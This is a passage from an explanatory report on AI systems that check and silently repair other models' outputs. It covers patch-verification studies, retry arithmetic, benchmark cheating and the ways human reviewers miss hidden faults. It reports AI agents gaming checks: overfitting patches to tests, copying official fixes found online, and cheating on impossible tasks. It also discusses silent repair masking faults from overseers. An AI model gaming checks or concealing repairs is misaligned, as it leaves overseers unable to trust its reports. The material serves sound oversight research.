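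The gain came mainly from the continued attacks. Showing the patching agent the first attack raised the two figures by only 2.7 and 5.0 percentage points, which could be chance, while attacking the patched program added another 3.8 and 15.4. In one case, seeing the first attack led to a worse patch, because the agent closed only the route that the attack used, whereas the model working without an attack had closed several. This agrees with the result for Go, where giving the agent a proof of concept mostly helped it write patches that stopped that proof of concept.

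Using a better model also helped. With GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the full process blocked 92.1% of the attacks that the official fixes stop and 79.5% of the others. GPT-5.6-luna, from OpenAI, ended up with an acceptable patch for only 66 of the 101 vulnerabilities, mostly because human reviewers rejected its patches for reasons such as weakened security code or unintended changes to the program's behavior. The patches they accepted blocked 90.9% of the attacks that the official fixes stop. As with GenProg, stricter checking caused some bad repairs to be rejected.

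### How much a single proof of concept overstates success

Iranmanesh and colleagues also tested patches from other repair systems. One of these, LoopRepair, had a reported total of 30 patched vulnerabilities out of 40. Each patch had passed LoopRepair's own check, which used a single crashing input. On the 39 vulnerabilities where a comparison was possible, only 10 patches blocked every attack that the official fix blocks.

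*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that judging patches by the proof of concept alone inflates the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. At that rate, a system that seemed to fix 55% of vulnerabilities would really fix about 30%. The study set 213 tasks in C/C++ and tested each patch on a collection of crashing inputs and on harmless ones. The crashing inputs came from fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones cause a crash.

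They also found that agents often reproduce the developers' own patches from memory. Le and colleagues saw more direct copying in trial runs with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With web access on, the agent looked up one of the bugs, fetched the official fix and followed it, and its patch passed all the tests. Results on old, public bugs may therefore overstate how well models can fix new ones, because an agent can't look up or remember a fix that doesn't exist yet.

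### Results from the AI Cyber Challenge

The largest trial of automatic security repair so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams built systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, compares the teams' systems with two general-purpose agents on vulnerabilities from the final. Experts read the agents' patches that had passed every automatic check and found mistakes in 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (37.7%) and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent (45.6%).

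The more accurate systems in the contest got 16–21% of their patches wrong. They tested their patches with several attacks, fuzzed the patched program, or had a language model reconsider the patch. One team had no wrong patches, probably in part because it discarded so many.

This suggests that stronger checks help, but the teams' systems also differed from the two agents in many other ways, and more than two-thirds of the patches from two other teams were wrong. The counts also vary by source. *ATLANTIS* (2025), by the winning team, reports passing patches for 42 vulnerabilities, of which the organisers accepted 31 after manual inspection. On those figures, the share of failures is 26% rather than 16%.

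Many of the wrong patches treated only the symptom. When a program was stuck in an infinite loop, for example, agents often capped the number of repetitions instead of correcting the condition that should have ended the loop. Other patches removed the vulnerability but broke something else. One patch to image-handling code produced the wrong colours at edges because it mishandled neighbouring pixels. Testing the patch against more attacks would not reveal this mistake, because the patch does stop the attacks. To catch it, an overseer also needs better functional tests or a person who knows what the image should look like.

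### What thorough checking costs

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) counts a patch as only partial in its evaluation if the patch stops the known crash and passes the project's tests, but 12 hours of fuzzing turns up a related crash. It also cites an estimate that a human expert needs about 16 minutes to review a patch. Human review is much quicker for a single patch, but computers can fuzz hundreds of patches at once.

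Google uses both machines and people to fix security holes in open-source software. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that projects had already adopted 72 security fixes from its AI agent, CodeMender. The agent now writes patches for holes that Google's free fuzzing service finds. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google checks that each of these patches compiles, stops the crash and doesn't fail any functional tests. A third of Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches passed, or nearly passed, similar checks but then failed the developers' tests.

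For now, Google's engineers also read every patch before it goes out, which Kilian and Ingram describe as a temporary measure during the beta phase. After that, much of the job of spotting bad patches may fall to the volunteers who maintain the software. They will at least know there was a vulnerability, because the patch comes with a report of it.

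## Repeating a repair until the check passes

When a repair fails its check, the overseer usually asks for another, as RAIL Guard did up to three times, and releases the first one that passes. Retrying completes more tasks, but each extra attempt is also another chance for a wrong repair to pass the check.

Three probabilities determine how often that happens:

- c is the chance that an attempt is correct.
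- t is the chance that the check accepts a correct attempt.
- a is the chance that the check accepts a wrong one.

An attempt is correct and accepted with probability ct, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − c)a. Among accepted attempts, then:

> correct share = ct / (ct + (1 − c)a)

Suppose an overseer handles 1,000 equally difficult tasks with c = 0.5, t = 0.95 and a = 0.1. The first round releases 475 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones, so about 90% are correct. The overseer then repairs the other 475 again, with the same odds. After three rounds it has released 808 correct outputs and 85 wrong ones, which is still about 90% correct. But the number of wrong outputs released has risen by 70%, because the overseer rejects only 107 tasks, instead of the 475 it would have rejected after one round.

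*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calls this share the precision ceiling. As attempts accumulate, the chance that a task ends with a correct output approaches the ceiling but never exceeds it.

The formula can also be written as odds:

> odds that an accepted attempt is correct = c/(1 − c) × t/a

The check affects these odds only through the ratio t/a. If t is low, the overseer discards good attempts but can usually make up for this by trying again. If a is high, trying again releases more wrong outputs.

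### Hard tasks stay in the loop

Real tasks vary in difficulty. In data that Iyengar analysed, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark in 27% of attempts on average. Ten attempts produced at least one correct answer for 61% of the problems, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. If every problem had been equally hard, the figure would have been 96%.

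Now suppose that half of the 1,000 tasks are easy (c = 0.8) and half are hard (c = 0.05), with t = 0.95 and a = 0.1 for both:

| Round | Tasks attempted | Correct outputs released | Wrong outputs released | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 404 | 58 | 88% |
| 2 | 539 | 104 | 43 | 71% |
| 3 | 392 | 36 | 35 | 50% |

The generator and the check work as well in later rounds as in the first, but easy tasks pass and drop out, so hard tasks make up 80% of those remaining after round one and 98% after round three. In every round, only a third of the accepted attempts at hard tasks are correct. If the overseer kept repairing outputs until every task passed, it would release 346 wrong outputs.

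The email about the kettle is an extreme case because c is close to zero while the wrong customer's record is in the generator's input. With c = 0 and a = 0.1, the chance of releasing a wrong answer is 10% after one attempt, 27% after three and 65% after ten.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this effect in code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had several models write 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They accepted the first solution that passed the original tests, then checked it against a much larger set of tests. The more attempts they allowed, the more often the accepted solution was wrong. They also attribute this to easy problems being solved first, which leaves the harder ones for later attempts. The error rate rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but gradually for the Code Llama models, and they could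 not explain the difference.

### Measured values of t and a

The check in these examples is better than the tests that AI agents currently write for themselves on difficult software tasks. *SWEPatchTest* ran such tests on 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks. The last two columns below apply the formula to its results.

| Agent that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted (t) | Wrong patches rejected | Upper limit on a | Correct share if c = 0.8 | Correct share if c = 0.05 |
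|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 0.11 | 95% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 0.14 | 95% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 0.16 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 0.26 | 92% | 13% |

The values of a are upper limits because some test runs were inconclusive, and the benchmark counts these as neither acceptance nor rejection. The true shares may therefore be somewhat higher. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that most agents found easy to test, and it takes its labels from the projects' official tests, which are sometimes wrong.

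For easy tasks, any of these checks would do. For hard ones, at least four out of five accepted patches could be wrong.

The errors also cluster in ways that averages don't show. GPT-5.6-sol's tests reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks, the best result of any agent. One of its failures involved Caddy, a web server that could not start if a setting listed more than one address. The agent's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which nobody had asked for. A test like this rejects some correct patches every time, so repeated attempts only favour patches that happen to meet its mistaken requirement.

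The share of wrong outputs that a check accepts, *a*, also depends on the model that produced them. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted solutions from weaker models were more often wrong. These findings can both be true because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

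### How feedback from the check raises a

So far, each attempt has been independent of the last. If the overseer explains why an attempt failed, c may rise, because the generator can use the explanation to fix a real fault. But a may rise too, because the generator can overfit to the check, as GenProg did. If feedback doubles the odds that an attempt is correct but triples a, more outputs pass, but a smaller share of them are correct.

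In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) tested repeated repair on 449 software tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both the patches and the tests. Initially, 229 patches passed the model's tests, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the developers' own tests. For the other 220 tasks, the model received the failing test and could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. Another 22 patches then passed the model's tests, but 14 of these (63.6%) failed the developers' tests.

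In one case, the web framework Django displayed stored data in the wrong format. The generated test checked only one ordinary value. The revised patch displayed that value correctly but replaced any value it could not convert with a placeholder for empty fields. The developers' tests required the value itself to appear in those cases.

Task difficulty, as well as feedback, could explain the jump from 21.8% to 63.6%. The 220 tasks were the ones left over after the first round, so they were probably harder, and the three-round example shows that this alone can lower the correct share. When the loop told the model only that it had failed, 8 of the 14 patches that passed were wrong (57.1%). Hiding the test therefore did not solve the problem, but 14 patches are too few to tell how much harm the extra detail did.

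*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by using tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

### Asking several checkers

Another approach is to make the check harder to pass. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes a method called Repeated Checking with Regeneration, in which several copies of a language model vote on each output. If enough approve, the system releases the output. Otherwise the generator starts over without feedback, and this repeats until an output passes.

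They tested it on two tasks with older OpenAI models. In the first, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and the generator gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. A single checker approved 73% of the correct answers and 21% of the wrong ones. In the second, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret, and revealed it 22% of the time. With six checkers, the failure rates among released outputs fell to 15.6% on the maths task and 3.2% on the password task.

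According to the paper, four of the six checkers had to approve. But its predicted failure rates, 15.5% and 2.2%, follow from its formula only if the threshold is three. A threshold of four would give about 4% and 0.4%, so the experiment probably used three.

The simplest version of the formula assumes that votes are independent and that every wrong answer is equally likely to receive one. On those assumptions, Watts and Sokol estimate that the maths system could reach one failure in a trillion at 50 times the cost of no checking. When they allowed for some wrong answers being more convincing than others, the estimate rose to about 109 times.

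Even the second estimate relies on a small sample of responses. The sample would probably miss a rare wrong answer that nearly every checker approves, yet a strict vote favours such an answer. The guarantee holds only if some safe response gets more approval than every unsafe one, and Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can be sure of this when there are so many possible responses.

Iyengar's data show that AI judges can often make the same mistakes. Of 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a set of maths questions, a third were each accepted by at least six of eight different AI judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the extra votes did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the extra votes cut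 the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. An overseer therefore needs to measure how often its judges are wrong together before adding more.

### Security over many rounds of revision

Repeated revision can also damage parts of an output that were fine. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) took ten programs with no known vulnerabilities and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times for each of four kinds of request, with no human involvement. This produced 400 versions. The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

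The paper's headline figure, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give a baseline and the original programs had no critical vulnerabilities. The experiment also didn't test a repair loop, since no program had to pass a check and most of the requests were for speed, new features or general improvement. Only 38 of the 387 vulnerabilities came from requests for better security.

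Feedback about actual security flaws can improve code. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), the average share of secure programs across five models rose from 70.7% to 79.4% over three rounds. Most of the gain came in the first one or two rounds, and later rounds occasionally undid earlier repairs.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied a setup closer to an overseer's loop. Two models wrote configuration files for cloud services and revised them for up to five rounds, using error reports from a security scanner. In 13.8% of 5,968 runs, a security rule that had passed in one round failed in the next. This figure includes cases where the rule failed for only some of the parts of the file it applied to. It drops to 3.3% if we count only rules that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere.

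Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after round three. The average pass rate rose from 73.2% to 83.1% by then, peaked at 83.4% in round four and fell to 82.6% in round five. That drop is weak evidence that the fifth revision did harm, because files that passed everything had already left the loop.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) looked for regressions that a scanner has no rules to detect. They had GPT-5-Nano revise programs for ten rounds, and in one condition rejected any revision in which a scanner found a new vulnerability. This cut the share of programs that got worse by the scanner's measure from 11.5% to zero. But an AI reviewer that played no part in the loop found hidden security damage in 20.8% of the programs, compared with 12.5% when there was no scanner. In one example, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated users'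 input, and the scanner reported nothing.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the scanner encouraged the model to make riskier changes. But the percentages correspond to 20 and 12 programs out of 96, a difference that could be due to chance. The result more strongly supports the conclusion that passing the scanner in every round did not prevent hidden damage.

### Separate checks, fewer attempts and a record of both

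An overseer can run a separate final check on the outputs the loop accepts. In the three-round example, the loop accepts 544 correct outputs and 136 wrong ones. A final check with the same t and a, but with mistakes independent of the first check's, would cut the wrong outputs to 14 and also reject 27 correct ones. If the final check missed many of the same errors as the first and accepted half of the wrong outputs, 68 would remain.

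The final check should use different evidence from the repair loop, and the generator should not receive its reasons for rejecting an output. Otherwise, repairs will be aimed at passing that check too. Even good tests lose some of their value when they guide repairs. When Ahmed and colleagues let the loop use the developers' own tests, 13 of the 223 patches that passed still broke something else.

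The right cap on attempts depends on how much harm a wrong output does. If a wrong output does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, and a rejection does neither, a round is worth running only if more than 80% of the outputs it releases are correct. In the example, that rules out a second round. At the same ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models they analysed, even if computing cost nothing. When the ratio was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

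*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that giving the hardest tasks the most attempts is often a mistake, even with a perfect check. Suppose the overseer fixes the number of attempts in advance, and each attempt at a task has a chance p of success. Adding one more to the k attempts already planned raises the expected number of solved tasks by p(1 − p)^k, because the extra attempt matters only if the first k all fail. For a fourth attempt, this increase is largest when p is 25%, so nearly hopeless tasks should get few attempts. Bae could improve on giving every task the same number of attempts only with good advance information about which tasks were solvable, and the improvement almost disappeared once the check accepted 5% of wrong answers.

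The generator can sometimes help decide when to stop. When *ImpossibleBench* let agents stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Finally, the overseer can record how many attempts each output took. In the example, an output accepted in round one has an 88% chance of being correct, while one accepted in round three has a 50% chance, though both passed the same check. A person who reviewed only the outputs that needed more than one attempt would read about a third of the released outputs, including 58% of the wrong ones.

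## What human reviewers lose when repairs are silent

A record of repairs helps only if somebody reads it. Otherwise, an overseer can repair more drafts each month while the outputs people see look unchanged. Engineers encountered this problem decades ago with automatic controls in factories and aircraft.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the work left to human operators once a machine runs an industrial process, which is mostly to watch it and take over if something goes wrong. Bainbridge noted that sudden breakdowns are fairly easy to spot, but gradual failures are harder because automatic control can "camouflage" them by correcting for each change, so the trend doesn't show until it is beyond control.

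Suppose a controller keeps a tank of liquid at 80°C while the heater slowly fails. The controller turns up the power a little each day, so the thermometer still reads 80. Eventually the power reaches its maximum and the temperature drops. An operator who watched only the thermometer had no warning, although the power setting had been rising for weeks. Bainbridge wanted automatic equipment to monitor unusual changes like this, and argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously". When an overseer repairs a generator's outputs, the released outputs are like the thermometer reading, and the number of repairs is like the power setting.

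Telling people to watch more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Operators also stop monitoring equipment properly when it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log is a traditional remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can check them, the person can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a fluent email about a refund without opening the customer's account can judge only whether the email seems acceptable.

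### Two autopilots that hid a fault

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, described two flights on which an autopilot compensated for a fault. On one, in 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine. This would have turned the plane to the right, but the autopilot held the plane steady until it could no longer compensate. The plane then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

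On the other flight, which a captain reported to a NASA safety database in 1987, fuel was leaking from one wing. The autopilot kept the plane level as the wings went out of balance. The second officer noticed that the number 3 tank was losing fuel although all the engines were drawing from number 2. The captain then noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the plane, which was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, started to roll.

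Norman blamed such incidents on missing feedback, while many others blamed too much automation. He imagined a captain handing control to a human first officer instead of an automated system. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have looked for the cause.

Norman also described a case that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod. The first officer hadn't realised that the captain was incapacitated, possibly dead. He had called out that the plane was too low and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied to anything, so his silence wasn't a warning sign.

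Both crews in the autopilot cases had the information they needed, because an autopilot moves the same controls that the pilots use, and the turning wheel was visible. Norman later took part in an informal simulator re-run of the fuel leak, and the second officer again missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the report of the original incident. The wheel was not very noticeable to a crew with other things to do. Similarly, an unread log of repairs makes it possible to investigate afterwards, but it doesn't alert anyone that something is wrong.

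The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) complicates Norman's account of the China Airlines flight. According to the report, the crew knew about the engine trouble and were trying to fix it. The captain left the autopilot on for about three minutes and 40 seconds after the thrust became uneven, and concentrated on the falling airspeed. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it turned the control wheel further and further left, to 22.9 degrees. The captain's hands were off the wheel, and he didn't normally look at it when scanning his instruments. By the time he disconnected the autopilot, the plane had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right.

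The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". But it gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and one of those instruments, right beside the airspeed indicator, showed the roll.

The captain knew there was a fault, but he didn't know how much the autopilot was compensating for it or how little more it could compensate. Similarly, a shop needs to know how often the overseer masks card numbers and whether the masking is becoming more frequent, not just that it sometimes happens.

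Reporting a fault doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed, either. Crews had reported the same engine for losing thrust on two earlier flights. After the first report, mechanics inspected the engine, drained the fuel filter and found nothing wrong with the part they tested, but the engine lost thrust again three days later.

### What a sample of 100 outputs reveals

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs a week, of which 500 are faulty. The overseer never flags a good output. It catches 400 of the faulty ones and repairs 360 correctly, so it releases 40 bad repairs along with the 100 faults it missed. Then an update doubles the generator's fault rate, while the overseer catches and fixes the same proportion of faults as before.

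| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 500 | 1,000 |
| Drafts the overseer flags | 400 | 800 |
| Drafts it truly fixes | 360 | 720 |
| Faults it releases if it repairs | 140 | 280 |
| Faults expected in a sample of 100 released outputs | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Refusals if it rejects instead | 400 | 800 |

A reviewer who reads 100 released outputs a week and recognises every fault will find an average of 1.4 faults a week before the update and 2.8 after it. Weekly samples vary too much for this to be a clear signal. If the reviewer investigates whenever a sample contains at least three faults, 17% of weeks before the update will cause a false alarm, and 47% of weeks after it will look normal. To have roughly an 80% chance of noticing the change within a week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the reviewer would have to read about 600 outputs.

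Rejection would make the reviewer's sample only slightly more informative. The reviewer would expect about 1.0 fault per 100 released outputs before the update and 2.2 after it. But refusals would rise from 400 to 800, and chance alone would rarely change that number by more than about 40. People who aren't looking for a problem would also notice, because 400 more customers would get a stock message instead of an answer, and some would complain.

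Rejection provides this visibility, but in a normal week it also withholds 360 outputs that the overseer could have repaired correctly, to stop 40 bad repairs. The shop can avoid most of this loss by letting the overseer repair drafts and counting how many it flags. The overseer would still flag 400 drafts one week and 800 another, and reviewers would learn as much about the generator from those counts as from counts of refusals.

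A reviewer who counts flags can still miss a problem with the repairs. If the overseer kept flagging 400 drafts a week but fixed only 200, it would release 300 faults instead of 140, and the count would not change. To detect this, the reviewer should sample repaired outputs separately. A sample of 100 would contain about 10 faults in a normal week and 50 after the repairs got worse. Neither method detects a new kind of fault that the overseer doesn't recognise.

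Statistics based on conversations with users also miss repaired faults. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) classifies failures as visible if the user noticed and reacted, and invisible if the user didn't. If an overseer properly repaired a fault before the user saw it, the conversation would contain no failure of either kind. Even a company that found every fault in its saved conversations would estimate the generator's fault rate before the update at 1.4%, when it was 5%.

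### Nurses who fixed problems without reporting them

People can also hide faults by repairing them. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine US hospitals and recorded 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, in which someone did a task wrongly or did an unnecessary one. The other 166 were problems that interfered with a nurse's work, such as missing medication or broken equipment.

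For 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what was necessary to continue caring for the patient, without looking into the cause or telling anyone who could prevent the problem from recurring. Just 7% of responses went further, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted any action that drew attention to the problem.

In one case, a nurse on a night shift ran out of clean sheets and took several sets from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, and the fix took a few minutes. But nobody responsible for supplying sheets learned of the shortage, and the other unit may have run short too. Tucker and Edmondson call the resulting balance illusory. The ward seems to cope because each fix removes the immediate obstacle, but the cause remains and the extra work wears people out.

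The nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift, or about 7%, to failures like these. The article later uses 8% to estimate that a 200-bed hospital loses $256,000 a year in nursing time. At 7%, the estimate would be nearer $220,000.

The sample was also unusual because the researchers chose eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, and the ninth, a small community hospital, supplied 34% of the observation time. The 93% is not an estimate for hospitals in general, but it does show that skilled and dedicated staff can hide problems. The nurses' dedication was part of the reason. Many of those interviewed felt gratified when they solved a problem on their own, and most thought their manager expected them to. Tucker and Edmondson argue that an employee who quietly corrects other people's mistakes is less useful to the organisation than one who also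 tells them about the mistakes.

A nurse who reports missing sheets loses time with patients and may look incompetent. Neither problem applies to an AI overseer, which can easily record every repair. The difficulty is getting a person to pay attention to the records.

*The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees' Response to Operational Failures* reports a later laboratory experiment that came closer to comparing easy repair with visible failure. Nurses had to give medication without knowing that two of the supplies were missing. Half worked near a pharmacy that had the supplies, and half worked far from it. The nurses far from the pharmacy were more likely to suggest an improvement, but they were less likely to solve the problem in a way that hospital policy allowed, since risky, forbidden supplies were also within reach.

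This suggests making failures inconvenient gets people to report them, but may also push them towards something worse. An employee whose AI drafts keep getting blocked might complain to the people who run the generator, or paste the customer's details into a chatbot with no overseer. In a second experiment, nurses far from the pharmacy followed policy more often if they had good access to the person responsible for the process.

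### Experiments on people and machine-made patches

Several experiments have tested how well programmers judge machine-made repairs, and having the patches does not always help. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, asked two groups of developers to fix faulty C programs and showed both groups the faulty line. One group also received five machine-made patches, exactly one of which was correct. That group was no faster and produced no more correct fixes.

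Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, had 20 participants carry out 160 repair tasks. Help from repair tools increased the number of bugs participants fixed correctly, but it also reduced the correctness of their patches. Participants spent longer on incorrect machine-made patches and were still easily misled by them. In *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020), developers did worse on a task with 24 incorrect patches than on one with 8, though an incorrect patch could help if it changed the right place and was partly correct.

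In a pilot study of security repairs at the University of Trento, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026, *Helpful or Harmful?*) predicted that programmers with AI help would produce more "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests but fail a security test. Eight PhD students each repaired two vulnerable Python programs by hand and two with GPT-4o-mini, with 20 minutes for each. They could run the visible tests as often as they liked. Hidden tests then tried other attacks on the final version.

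| | By hand (16 submissions) | With AI help (16 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Passed all the security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |

The result went against the prediction, but it is very weak evidence. If AI help made no difference, two fake fixes among 32 submissions would both come from the manual half about a quarter of the time. Participants said they trusted the assistant's output with little verification, and that trust could still cause trouble when the assistant is wrong. Biolo and colleagues plan a main study with 60 freelance developers and 30 minutes per program.

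The Trento participants knew that every program had a vulnerability, but reviewers of an overseer's output usually don't know whether there is anything to find. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 Python programmers in a situation closer to the reviewers'. Each programmer had six tasks and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks provided. On the other two it had an obvious defect, which failed the checks and came with a comment that exposed the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

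Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The missed defects resemble plausible but wrong repairs, since the code passed its check and looked finished.

An obvious failure may have made participants more careful, but only for a short time. When a silent defect came right after an obvious failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the effect is real, an overseer that silently repairs obvious faults also removes people's reminders to look for less obvious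 ones.

Participants also improved after learning about failures they had missed. Halfway through, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them the results of their first three solutions. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before seeing these results and 18 of 35 afterwards, though their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

None of these experiments compares silent repair with visible rejection, and nobody seems to have run one that does. It would not be hard to design. Three groups could review the same generator for several weeks, one seeing silently repaired outputs, one seeing repaired outputs with the changes marked, and one seeing refusals. The researchers could make the generator worse halfway through and record how long each group took to notice. For now, the case against silent repair is based on arithmetic and on evidence from other kinds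 of work.

### Ways to disclose a repair

The most basic form of disclosure is to keep the original draft. Without it, nobody can check whether a repair removed something true or find out why the generator went wrong. In the kettle example, the original contains the other customer's card number, which is the best clue that the generator was reading the wrong record. The shop doesn't want that number kept in a log, so it should restrict access to the originals and delete them after a set time.

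The overseer can show people what it changed and why. A reviewer who sees a card number crossed out in an email about a refund has a reason to ask whose card it was. The customer needs less detail, but if the overseer rewrote the amount of her refund, telling her would give her a reason to check it against her bank statement.

Showing reviewers everything doesn't work well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using a web-browsing agent that displays each of its steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, although they could see the full record. Participants found the record repetitive and too long, and some asked for a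 clearer display of what had changed when the agent revised its plan.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary, each with twelve participants. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. People who saw the flowchart tended to accept a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. A list of assumptions might have helped the shop, since it would have included "this payment belongs to this customer".

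A further experiment tested a new display based on that list. Participants found errors faster than with the original display but were about as accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A company should therefore test a disclosure screen by planting known faults and counting how many its reviewers find, not just by asking whether they like the screen.

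For software, it can help to show reviewers how a repair changes the program's behavior as well as its code. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) tested a tool that lets programmers compare how patched programs behave as they run, and reports that it cut debugging time by a third. A label alone probably does less. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers saw the same code with or without a header identifying it as AI-generated, and the label led them to spend more time but not to look more closely. Biolo and colleagues describe a study of 76 people in which researchers had manipulated ChatGPT to recommend the insecure hash function MD5, and warnings did not overcome participants' reliance on ChatGPT.

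Even an attentive reviewer will misjudge some repairs. Wu and colleagues report that automatically generated tests exposed several patches that had been wrongly labeled correct.

### Repair rates and alarms

Because reviewers miss so much in individual outputs, the repair rate may be the most useful thing to disclose. The overseer should report it as a share of all drafts, so that extra repairs in a busy week don't suggest the generator is failing, and break it down by type of fault and generator version. It should also report how many attempts the repairs took and how many drafts reached the limit. These figures show how hard the overseer is working and how close it is to failing, as the angle of the control wheel did for the autopilot on the China Airlines flight.

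Sending an alert for every repair would be a mistake. In the example with 10,000 outputs, somebody would receive 400 alerts in a normal week, 360 of them about faults the overseer had already fixed. Bainbridge warned that large numbers of flashing red lights confuse operators, and Norman criticised cockpits in which each instrument had its own alarm with a single fixed threshold.

Suppose instead that the overseer sends one alert when the weekly total reaches 460. Random variation would almost never push the total that high, but if the fault rate doubled, the alert would go off in the first week. Suppose the shop then divides the same repairs into 50 categories, averaging eight a week each, and sets an alert for any category that reaches 17. It will get at least one false alarm about one week in six, even if the generator never changes. Real demand varies more than this calculation assumes,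 so false alarms would be more frequent. A few alerts on broad totals would probably work better, with the detail available to anyone who investigates.

Reviewers should compare the number of repairs each week with a fixed baseline, not just with the previous week. If repairs rose by 2% a week, no single week would look unusual, but the weekly number would double in about 35 weeks. Bainbridge worried about this kind of slow drift.

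Norman wanted feedback more like a good crew's conversation, and admitted in 1989 that nobody knew how to build it for faults in general. Language models make it more feasible. A model could read the repair log and write a short weekly note, for example that the overseer had masked twice as many card numbers in refund emails as in the previous month, and that most belonged to other customers. Nobody seems to have tested whether such notes help, and a model could miss the pattern, as the AI reviewers of security fixes missed vulnerabilities.

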